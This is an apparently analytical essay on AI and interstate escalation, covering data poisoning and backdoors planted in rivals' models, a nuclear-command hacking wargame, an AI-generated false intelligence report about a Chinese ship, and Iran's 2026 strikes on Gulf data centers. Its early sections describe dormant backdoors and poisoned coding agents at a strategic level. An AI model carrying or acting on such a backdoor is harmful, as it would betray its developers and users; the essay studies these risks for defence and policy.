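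Even a failed attack can be expensive for the victim. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that attackers can often cause harm cheaply, while defenders spend heavily to detect it, check their systems and restore them. A developer that finds a few hundred poisoned documents has to consider what else it missed. An attacker may therefore be able to raise a rival's costs cheaply by poisoning its data, but can't rely on this to stop the rival.

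### Whether deniability calms or inflames

Deniability makes it easier for the victim not to retaliate. *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by an American reserve officer, observes that a poisoned model's mistakes look like a software defect or an ordinary decline in accuracy, with "no clear act of war". The victim may blame its own engineers or, if it suspects a rival, quietly repair the model. The European Union responded to the Pravda network's owner with sanctions.

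But the same deniability means that suspicion can fall on failures that nobody caused. Suppose a fifth of training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and half would fail if a rival sabotaged them. Before a run begins, its developer thinks that the chance of sabotage is *s*. If the run fails, Bayes' rule gives the chance that sabotage was involved as

0.5*s* / (0.5*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)).

In calm times, *s* might be 1 percent, and the failure raises it to only 2.5 percent, so the developer will sensibly look for a bug. In a crisis, officials might put *s* at 30 percent, and the same failure raises it to 52 percent. These invented numbers show how officials could conclude that an ordinary bug was probably sabotage without any evidence from the run itself. An innocent rival would have no good way to clear itself.

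Discovery could also come at a bad time. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned behavior can lie dormant until a crisis triggers it, while defenders remain unsure whether their models are clean. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives poisoning an American coding agent in 2028. Its developer finds out nine months later, when banks, defense contractors and government agencies have filled their systems with the agent's code, and nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. During a military standoff, officials might take the backdoor for the opening move of a war, as they might an intruder in a military network. That escalation would be inadvertent, since the order to plant the backdoor could be years old, the people behind it may have forgotten the operation, and their government could not remove the poison from a finished model.

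Sabotage can also harm third parties. Poisoned web pages can reach every developer that scrapes the web, including the attacker's own. A backdoor in an open model passes to the products that other companies build on it, so American sabotage of a popular Chinese model could endanger American businesses. An attacker can limit the harm by choosing a trigger that only its target is likely to meet, as Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests, but everyone else would still be running a model with a backdoor. A careful government might hold back for this reason. If it went ahead and was discovered, it could face complaints from countries uninvolved in the dispute.

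Good records would make false suspicions of sabotage less likely. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can secretly alter and a record of where training data came from, mainly to catch attackers. The same records could also help a developer convince its government that a training run failed because of the developer's own mistake.

### Why secret damage does not deter

Sabotage can deter a project only if its owner expects it. Suppose a government hopes to gain *V* from an AI project that costs *C*, and believes that a rival will ruin the project with probability *q*. It goes ahead if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *C*. A secret attack may ruin the project, but it does not change *q*, because the government blames something else for the failure. The government may decide that the work is harder than it thought. More likely, it fixes what it thinks is the fault and tries again, as Iran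 did when it replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had broken.

The rival does not have to know about any particular attack, as long as it knows that attacks are possible and thinks one is likely. Published experiments now show any government that attacks are possible. In one, a backdoor survived a full course of clean training. But the experiments probably raise *q* only a little, because they don't show that a particular adversary can reach a particular project.

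The adversary could prove that it can poison a rival's model by revealing an attack that worked. But the victim would then withdraw the model, look for the poisoned data and retrain. Unlike a missile shown in a parade, a backdoor is of little use once the victim knows about it. The victim could also use the adversary's confession to justify retaliation.

A state could also falsely claim to have poisoned a rival's model. Because it is so hard to prove that a model is clean, the rival might have to do almost as much checking as if the claim were true. But the rival might also retaliate for the supposed attack.

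A rival that takes the threat seriously can still continue its project. It can buy data from sources it trusts, screen its employees and stop building on foreign models, each of which is less burdensome than abandoning AI. It would also have reason to keep its projects more secret, as Iraq did after the raid on Osirak.

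## Attacks on military systems that depend on AI

Ruining a training run delays a model that nobody is using yet, but an attack on a model that an army already relies on could take effect during a crisis, when the victim has the least time to work out what went wrong.

That possibility is the best reason to doubt that cyber conflict will stay as calm as it has been. The victims of past attacks lost emails, websites, office computers or, in Iran's case, centrifuges, but their governments could still see what had happened, discuss it and choose a reply. Armed forces now use AI to sift intelligence, spot attacks, suggest responses and defend networks. If a rival corrupts that AI, officials have to judge how serious the attack is using tools it may have damaged.

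Military reliance on AI is growing quickly. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, presented a plan for an "AI-first" military. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the plan includes AI support for decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. China's armed forces have a doctrine called systems destruction warfare, which the Small Wars Journal article on attacks against AI describes as disabling an enemy's decision-making networks before and during a conflict. An AI system that helps commanders make decisions would be an obvious target.

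No state is publicly known to have disabled a nuclear-armed rival's military AI. The evidence comes from wargames about related attacks, theories of nuclear escalation, and one serious mistake that involved no attack.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

The most relevant experiment concerns nuclear command and control, the network through which leaders receive warnings and order a launch. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams, at the US Naval War College and Stanford and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, among other places. About 71 percent of the players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and roughly one in six was a nuclear expert.

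Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an imaginary country, Our State. Its neighbor, Other State, was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades Our State and considers using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, and the players then explained their reasoning in surveys.

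The researchers gave some teams, chosen at random, a cyber weapon that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. They also told some teams, again chosen at random, that Other State had the same kind of weapon against them. They described both weapons in nearly identical words.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | Used its cyber weapon (second scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
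|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon only | 41 percent | 82 percent | 21 percent |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness | 38 percent | 92 percent | 11 percent |
| A weakness only | 28 percent | Had none | 0 |
| Neither | 28 percent | Had none | 0 |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 percent of teams did in the second. One team impeached its head of state for pushing to use them. Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon.

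If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 percent is about six teams and 11 percent is three. The gap between those two groups could easily be due to chance, and so could the differences in alerts in the first scenario. But nine teams with the weapon used nuclear weapons and no team without it did, which is hard to explain by chance.

No team's plan in the game linked nuclear use to a fear of losing the ability to launch. Many theorists had expected that fear to make a government with a hackable command system launch early. Among players whose team had only this weakness, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

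The players with the cyber weapon were bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use only a cyberattack, 19 planned to combine one with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four planned to use only other means. Players often described the cyber weapon as covert and less likely to provoke escalation, although its purpose was to leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. The weapon was so attractive that just over 30 percent of the teams without it included it in their plans for the second scenario anyway.

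Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. Some teams created a secondary danger when they reacted to their weakness by letting junior commanders or machines decide whether to launch.

### What the game can and can't show

Teams were randomly assigned the weapon, so the game is a fair test of whether having it changed what players did. Teams also gave reasons in their written plans, which datasets of real incidents lack. There are no real cases to study instead, since no government is publicly known to have lost control of its nuclear forces to hackers.

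The 9 percent is not a forecast of how likely nuclear war is in a real crisis. The players knew that nobody would die. They also had no live opponent, so the game recorded only their opening moves, and the teams that hacked Other State never found out how a nuclear power behaves when it discovers that it can't launch.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon a worst case. They say a weapon this effective is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralized command system with few backups. Real attackers might be less confident than the players were, although the fact that some teams invented a weapon they didn't have gives reason to doubt this.

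The game also did not involve AI. Its cyber weapon blocked launches and did not feed anyone false warnings or bad advice. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for many more experimental wargames on how AI influences people making such decisions. Until researchers run them, extending the findings from hacked nuclear command to hacked military AI relies on reasoning about four mechanisms.

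### Using a capability before losing it

A state that expects to lose a weapon may be tempted to use it first. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that states could paralyze a rival's retaliatory forces without nuclear weapons, and notes that this may create incentives for preemption. AI could create the same pressure in a conventional war. If an army's advantage depends on AI that coordinates its drones and missiles faster than the enemy can, generals who fear losing that AI might argue for attacking while it still works.

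A simple calculation shows when the argument succeeds. Let *F* be the cost of starting a war now, and *L* the larger cost of fighting one after the enemy has disabled the AI. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy will do so, and assume that otherwise the crisis ends peacefully. Waiting then has an expected cost of *qL*, so striking first makes sense only if

*q* > *F*/*L*.

If *F* is 60 and *L* is 100, leaders should strike only if they think an attack on their AI is more than 60 percent likely. Copies of the model at other sites can serve as backups if the army has spare chips and working communications. If these backups cut *L* to 75, the threshold rises to 80 percent. An army that has stopped practicing its older methods has a higher *L*, which makes it more dangerous in a crisis.

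The formula may also explain why the vulnerable teams in the game held back. Players who doubted that their weapons would work had less to gain from going first, which amounts to a higher *F*. The same could be true of a general who suspects that an intruder has tampered with the targeting software.

Restraint may also depend on the balance of power, and the two countries in the game were equals. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 article by Schneider, suggests that a small nuclear state such as North Korea might strike first with little provocation if it thought it was losing control of its forces. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatened to use nuclear weapons preemptively if a fatal attack on important strategic targets seemed to be coming. A government in that position has few other options, so the calm of the vulnerable teams is weak evidence of how it would behave.

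### Losing trust in warnings

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* ranks attacks that exploit trust in data as the most dangerous for escalation, because operators usually notice when a sensor fails but can miss the corruption of one that keeps reporting. Once officials discover that an AI system has given them false analysis, they have to doubt all its other analysis, including what was accurate. They may then dismiss warnings of a real attack, or they may already have responded to an attack that never happened.

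Russian hackers carried out a broadly similar attack on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022. They cut off electricity in parts of the country during a wave of missile strikes, while the operators' dashboards showed nothing obviously wrong, according to the Small Wars Journal article. Missiles were already landing, so the deception did not start a war. In a crisis that had not yet turned violent, officials would have had to decide whether the blackout meant missiles were coming.

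Officials may also suspect an attack where there was none, as they might after a failed training run. Hoffman and Kim, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied how AI failures might affect American and Chinese decisions in a crisis. They point out that there is always some chance an AI system will behave unexpectedly, even without interference.

An attack on military AI could also spread further than the attacker intended. CSET's summary of *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* warns that this could trigger accidental escalation. For example, an attacker who wants to slow an enemy's logistics software may not know that the same model also helps sort reports of missile launches.

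Enemies can erode trust without attacking any computers. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, warned in August that enemies with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One (2026) reports that he fears doubt about what is true will make it harder for the United States to unite against an attack. Such doubt would favor hesitation over panic, which is safer during a false alarm but worse if the attack is real.

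### Handing over decisions in advance

A government that fears losing its command system can authorize junior commanders in advance to act without further orders, which is called predelegation. It can also set up a "dead hand", an automated system that launches if the leadership stops responding. Many vulnerable teams in Schneider and colleagues' game chose one of these, hoping to ensure that their forces could retaliate and to show Other State that hacking them was pointless.

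Giving retaliation orders in advance makes some sense as a deterrent, since an enemy gains less by disabling headquarters if everyone else already has orders. But it also gives more people, or machines, the chance to make a fatal mistake. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command. Under that order, a commander whose screens went dark would have to decide whether a hacker or a broken cable was the cause. Another team wanted to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if Our State lost the war.

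Better AI makes automated retaliation more tempting, because a system that can weigh several kinds of warning looks less reckless than a Cold War device that reacts only to a loss of contact with commanders. But the newer system is still software, so a state that adopts it to avoid relying on a hackable system will still be relying on one.

Governments could make the same bargain well below the nuclear level. Network defense is an obvious case, because AI agents attack faster than officials can meet. A government could allow its own agents to shut intruders out, which is fairly safe, or to strike back at the network the intruders came from. If agents were allowed to strike back, two states could exchange several rounds of attacks before a person on either side had read the first report. Nobody has documented such an exchange between states.

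### One system for two kinds of war

 

Entanglement means that the same equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* quotes the nuclear scholar James Acton, who argues that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides would have strong reasons to attack these shared systems to weaken the other's conventional operations. As the war went on, these attacks might badly degrade one or both sides' nuclear warning and communications, even though neither side intended that effect. The victim could easily mistake the damage for preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton stresses that attacks by either side could create this danger, and that scholars have paid little attention to Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems.

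Schneider's article adds that a network's shape matters. A centralized network passes everything through a few large hubs, which makes it efficient but easy to cripple. A dispersed network has many small hubs and many routes between them. She expects each combination to fail differently.

| | A few large hubs | Many small hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems share a network | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
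| Separate networks | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but slowest and most expensive |

Nobody has tested these hypotheses on real nuclear networks, but they are still useful for thinking about AI, which tends to push armed forces toward the top left. Large models run most cheaply in a few big data centers, and a general-purpose model can do many jobs at once. According to the summary of her interview on Horns of a Dilemma (2026), a national security podcast, Schneider is concerned about surveillance networks becoming more entangled with AI.

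AI also makes entanglement harder to see. Rival governments know roughly what most military satellites do, but a data center looks the same from outside whether it is scheduling fuel deliveries or analyzing missile warnings, and its owner can change its tasks overnight. An attacker that wants to avoid nuclear systems may therefore be unable to.

Dispersing copies of a model across small hubs protects it against missiles and power cuts but not against a flaw that every copy shares. A backdoor in the model could therefore affect many hubs at once.

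Separation also carries risk. Schneider argues that attackers will be more willing to strike a nuclear network deliberately if they can be sure which network it is. But an attacker that can distinguish nuclear networks from others can also avoid them, and in most wars it would have strong reasons to do so. Keeping nuclear warning on separate systems, with its own models or none, therefore looks like the better arrangement between large nuclear powers.

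### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. The original account, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), rests on four anonymous sources. No report indicates that anyone had attacked the chatbot.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report in the standard format, which apparently made it look like any other report, and it circulated within the military.

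Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command did not immediately comment.

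One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. The known facts support much less. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more provocative, and shots on deck even more so, but it would still have taken several more decisions to start a war between the two countries.

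The episode is better evidence about reliance on AI than about the risk of war. A single wrong answer passed through several people and set aircraft in motion, and the formatting hid its source. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. An enemy could have exploited the same weaknesses by planting such an answer, though it would have needed access to the system and some luck with the timing.

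### Backups, human checks and caution

Backups are the strongest reason to expect less escalation. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data meant for training exercises had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and stood down.

Checking one warning system against another works because independent systems seldom fail together. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 100, both will do so on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But if one AI model processes the data from both, a single fault can produce both alarms, so the second doesn't confirm the first. A backup for military AI therefore has to differ from the original, and a human team with access to the raw data would be more useful than another copy of the model.

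Human checks stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, but they don't always work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, but added that he could barely find people to work on targeting as early as 2017. Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organizations have no single standard for verifying what AI tells them. Officials also had time to recheck the report about the cargo ship, whereas they would have only minutes to check a report of incoming missiles.

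Doubt about one's own systems may be the best protection, if real leaders behave like the vulnerable teams in the wargame. But those teams' restraint applied mainly to nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 92 percent of the teams that had a cyber weapon and knew of a weakness in their own system used the weapon against the same kind of system on the other side. One of them reasoned that its own command system must already be compromised, so it should attack Other State's to gain time.

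Making attackers doubt that they would succeed would help more, since the attackers in the game took the greatest risks. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that an enemy can't be confident of disabling them. The equivalent for AI would be to let rivals see that an army regularly trains to fight without it. Schneider and colleagues also want governments to refrain from hacking nuclear command systems, but concede that no government could verify that its rivals were doing the same.

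## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Because the war had already begun, the strikes can show whether attacks on data centers widen a war, but not whether they start one.

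### What the drones damaged

Before sunrise on March 1, Shahed attack drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, that same morning, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon at first reported only that "objects" had struck one of the UAE sites and caused sparks and fire. The next day it said drones were responsible, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the Bahrain drone narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

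The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting ruined more equipment. People in the UAE lost access to banking, payment, taxi and food-delivery apps. The National (2026) reports that government bodies also depended on the damaged sites. The UAE sites were still not working normally on March 11.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. But Abuwasel (2026) points out in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the March strikes impaired two of the three UAE zones and one in Bahrain at the same time. An attacker can hit several zones at once, which accidents seldom do.

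In April a second zone failed in AWS's Bahrain region, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS announced on September 15 that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copying whatever they could still reach.

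### Iran's changing reasons

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army, claimed the strikes. It gave a different reason each time.

| Date in 2026 | Target, according to Iran | Iran's stated reason | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain | The sites supported enemy military and intelligence work | Amazon confirmed two direct hits and one nearby strike |
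| April 1 | Amazon in Bahrain | The United States and Israel kept assassinating Iranians | Amazon declined to comment on particular strikes |
| April 2 | Oracle in Dubai | Part of the same campaign against American companies | Dubai denied it |
| July 21 | Amazon in Bahrain | American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin | Satellite images showed damage at two sites |

Iran argued that the US military used the data centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). This was the only reason it gave that concerned how the sites were used. The April strike followed an ultimatum on March 31, when the IRGC named 18 companies and called American technology and AI firms the main element in designing and tracking assassinations. It promised to destroy company facilities "for every assassination in Iran",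 starting at 8 p.m. the next day (Novara Media, *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms*, 2026). The IRGC then presented the strike in Bahrain as its first punishment, China Daily (2026) reports.

The July attack used cruise missiles. *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (w.media, 2026) reports the IRGC's claim that it was avenging Darkhovin. *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's check of satellite images. The images don't show how severe the damage was. AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the missiles can't have interrupted much. Iran seems to have chosen the target mainly because it was American and within reach.

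Iran's original claim about military use is plausible in general but unproven for these sites. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March, notes that Amazon is one of four companies with a large Pentagon cloud contract. The US military also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude during the war, presumably on Amazon's computers. But US rules require contractors to keep government data inside the country or on Defense Department property unless an official authorizes an exception. The Gulf sites were not on American bases.

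According to Just Security, if the military used the sites at all, it more likely ran AI models there than stored data, because computing close to the fighting reduces delays. In late April UNIDIR still found no public information on whether the sites had contributed to military operations.

Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* offers two simpler explanations. Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to Washington, or it may have hit the data centers because they were large, fragile and without air defenses of their own. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also struck airports and hotels, so it is doubtful that the March strikes were a campaign against AI, whatever Iran said afterward. By April, though, Iran was singling out technology companies by name.

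### Whether the strikes widened the war

Iran had begun bombarding the UAE and Bahrain the day before it struck the data centers, so the data center strikes did not bring either country into the conflict. The question for escalation is whether anyone responded to those strikes in particular.

Hickey and colleagues write that on March 5 American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran "in response". That phrase is weak evidence that the strikes were retaliation. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* attributes a report of two such strikes to the nonprofit Holistic Resilience but does not call them retaliation. The United States and Israel were bombing targets across Iran anyway and could have had other reasons to hit these two.

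Later strikes on Iranian data centers had more obvious explanations. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data center linked to the state-run Bank Sepah. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the center held salary data for the IRGC and the regular army, and that the strike disrupted their pay. On April 6 an airstrike damaged the data center of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that Israel had said it was attacking military infrastructure inside Iranian universities.

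The strike on Sharif University of Technology hit a data center that supported Iran's AI platform, so it came closer to an attack on a national AI project than any of Iran's strikes in the Gulf. The university's president wrote that it destroyed servers and research data built up over decades. But by then the United States and Israel had killed Iran's supreme leader and bombed the country for five weeks, so nobody could isolate how losing one data center affected Iran's behavior.

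The UAE retaliated against Iran on a larger scale than it admitted at the time. ProPakistani's *UAE Secretly Attacked Iran With Help From US and Israel* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, from the first days of the war until the day after the April ceasefire was announced. Some hit Iranian energy facilities in response to Iranian attacks on Emirati oil and gas sites. According to Ynet's *UAE secretly struck Iran*, the UAE did not deny an earlier Journal report that it had bombed an Iranian refinery, and cited its right to respond to hostile acts. The UAE also closed Iranian-linked institutions in Dubai and restricted visas for Iranians.

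None of these accounts connects an Emirati action to the data centers, which were a small part of the bombardment that drew the UAE into the war. investingLive (2026) reports that Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE, so the two direct hits on Amazon account for fewer than one in a thousand. A government whose refineries and airports are under fire has little reason to retaliate separately for strikes on a cloud provider. The analyst H.A. Hellyer said that from the war's early days it had seemed "only a matter of time" before Gulf states became more involved (RUSI, *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran*, 2026).

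Iran's own choice of targets widened most clearly. On the day of the Bank Sepah strike, the IRGC-linked news agency Tasnim published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, including six IBM facilities and five each belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. According to SMEX, a digital rights group, Tasnim argued that more targets became legitimate as the conflict became an "infrastructure war". The ultimatum to 18 companies came three weeks later. This was vertical escalation as *Dangerous Thresholds* defines it, because Iran was adding a new kind of target.

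Iran's threats went much further than its attacks. As far as public reports show, Amazon is the only company on its lists whose data centers it definitely struck. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, of the US Naval War College, write for the Modern War Institute that an attack also damaged Oracle's Dubai site, but they don't address Dubai's denial.

The July attack also followed a wider escalation. Trump had declared the ceasefire over, and American forces had bombed Iran for ten nights in a row, saying they were protecting commercial shipping, according to *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026). Attacking data centers was a way for Iran to retaliate in an existing fight, and there is only weak evidence that these strikes made either side fight harder.

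In her CSIS article, Emily Harding urges Washington to announce that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, and to meet the first test with "decisive force". In March such a promise would have changed little, because the United States was already bombing Iran. In peacetime it might deter a deliberate attack, but it could also commit Washington to a fight over an accident, and the first damage in Bahrain may have been accidental.

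### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. It treats every object as either civilian or a military objective, and only military objectives may be attacked. Just Security sets out the test, which has two parts:

- The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
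- Destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that contains the test, but the test binds them as customary law. Revenge for an assassination or for the bombing of a power plant satisfies neither part of the test.

Whether a data center qualifies as a target depends mainly on what that building is used for. A Pentagon contract with Amazon does not make every Amazon site a target. A site used to analyze military intelligence or run military AI would qualify, but one that stores only civilian park rangers' personnel files would not.

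Just Security adds that a data center must be in military use when the attack happens, or almost certain to be used that way later. A state would therefore struggle to justify bombing one because it had once trained a model that a rival's military now uses, or because it was training a new model whose military use was still speculative. Many of the preventive attacks that strategists imagine would be one of these two kinds.

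An attacker must also establish before striking that the target is military. Under the prevailing view, it must treat the object as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said the March attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. By that account, Iran struck before it had the evidence that should justify a strike. If the sites had no military use and were not about to have one, the strikes were illegal. The public record doesn't settle whether the sites had a military use.

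Mixed use makes the law harder to apply. Under the dominant view, a building that contributes to military action becomes a military objective as a whole, even if most of its servers belong to banks and shops, the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). Governments disagree about how to count the civilian part:

- The United States and Israel do not count harm to the civilian parts of such a building separately, at least when an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest.
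- The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count that harm and take feasible steps to reduce it.

If American forces did use the Gulf sites, the American view would help Iran, because under that view Iran would not have had to consider the bank servers inside.

Even when the target is a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm means death, injury and physical damage, including indirect effects that the attacker could foresee. An outage that damaged people's health by cutting off critical medical services would count, but being locked out of a bank account would not unless it led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of data, or of a system's ability to function, counts as harm.

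These rules therefore leave out much of the harm that an attack on a data center does to an economy. The attacker may not be able to estimate that harm, because cloud companies rarely disclose whose services a building hosts. An army that keeps copies of its data elsewhere loses little when one site is destroyed, which makes the same civilian damage harder to justify. But civilian customers' backups also reduce that damage.

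The Red Cross holds that an attacker must also consider less harmful methods, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the military users. This view gives a state already at war a legal reason to prefer hacking to bombing, though it doesn't make sabotage lawful in peacetime.

Defenders must also take feasible steps to keep military targets away from civilians. South Korea keeps sensitive military data in its own defense data center, and Amazon supplies the Pentagon with self-contained units that can stand apart from civilian sites. Hickey and colleagues caution that separation may be impractical when a government buys an ordinary commercial service. Separation also helps only if the enemy knows about it and respects the distinction, and Harding doubts that Iran or Russia would.

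### What happened to the UAE's plans

Besides Amazon's buildings, the UAE stood to lose a 5-gigawatt AI campus that it is building in Abu Dhabi with American companies, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The agreement brought the UAE into the American AI industry, but it also put an American target close to Iran. Iran's military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in a video in early April, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

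UNIDIR warns that this danger extends to countries that have stayed out of a war. An army can use data centers almost anywhere, so an enemy trying to cut off that army's computing may feel compelled to strike in a neutral state. The host country would suffer for military decisions made elsewhere, and might not know what was running on the servers. Such a strike would be horizontal escalation, meaning that it would spread the war to another country. Iran's strikes in March did not do this only because Iran was already attacking the host countries.

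In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its AI data center plan after Iranian attacks. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile campus (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026, *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The authorities are also considering air defenses and putting some buildings underground. All six people spoke anonymously, and the plan may change again.

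Spreading data centers across separate sites would limit the damage from a few drones. Three drones that got through might cut the power shared by every building on a single campus, but they could disable at most three sites in a network of ten. However, having separate zones in the UAE did not protect Amazon from simultaneous failures, and sites anywhere in the country would still be within Iran's range. Amazon's customers recovered by moving to other regions, but the UAE can't move its computing abroad without giving up its aim of hosting it.

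Iran made the threat more explicit in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, head of its Supreme National Security Council, warned that it would target the Gulf's data centers, cables and AI sites if heavy fighting resumed. Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official vows to hit cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reports that he also called the latest American response in the peace talks "insufficient". The June memorandum between the two countries had collapsed within days of being signed, so the threat may have been partly a bargaining tool.

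Building in the Gulf has also become more expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations article on data center attacks reports rising insurance costs and says that neither Amazon nor its competitors can reasonably promise customers that the disruptions won't recur. Harding suggests that the US government act as a backup insurer if private policies don't cover acts of war. Contracts may also offer companies less protection than before. Hickey and colleagues explain that a clause that excuses a company after unforeseeable events may fail if the other side can show that the risk of war was known. The other side will be able to show this more easily in the Gulf after March.

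### Whether Iran deterred anyone

Iran's threats did not stop its enemies. The IRGC itself said the United States and Israel ignored its ultimatum and kept striking Iranians the next day. Sharif University's data center was bombed less than a week after the ultimatum, and the American strikes of July came after Iran had shown it could put an entire AWS region out of service. The United States and Israel evidently considered their aims in Iran more important than protecting some of Amazon's data centers.

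The companies and their host countries have also mostly stayed committed to Gulf data centers. Amazon is replacing equipment in the UAE and says it will support its customers in Bahrain "in the long term", though it doesn't promise another update there until early 2027. Vogt and Kollars observe that security concerns have not fully scared off investors, and that Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to data centers of several gigawatts. Some deterrence could be hard to see, since companies seldom announce that they have dropped a plan for the Gulf. But the visible response has been to disperse and protect the sites and to pay more for them.

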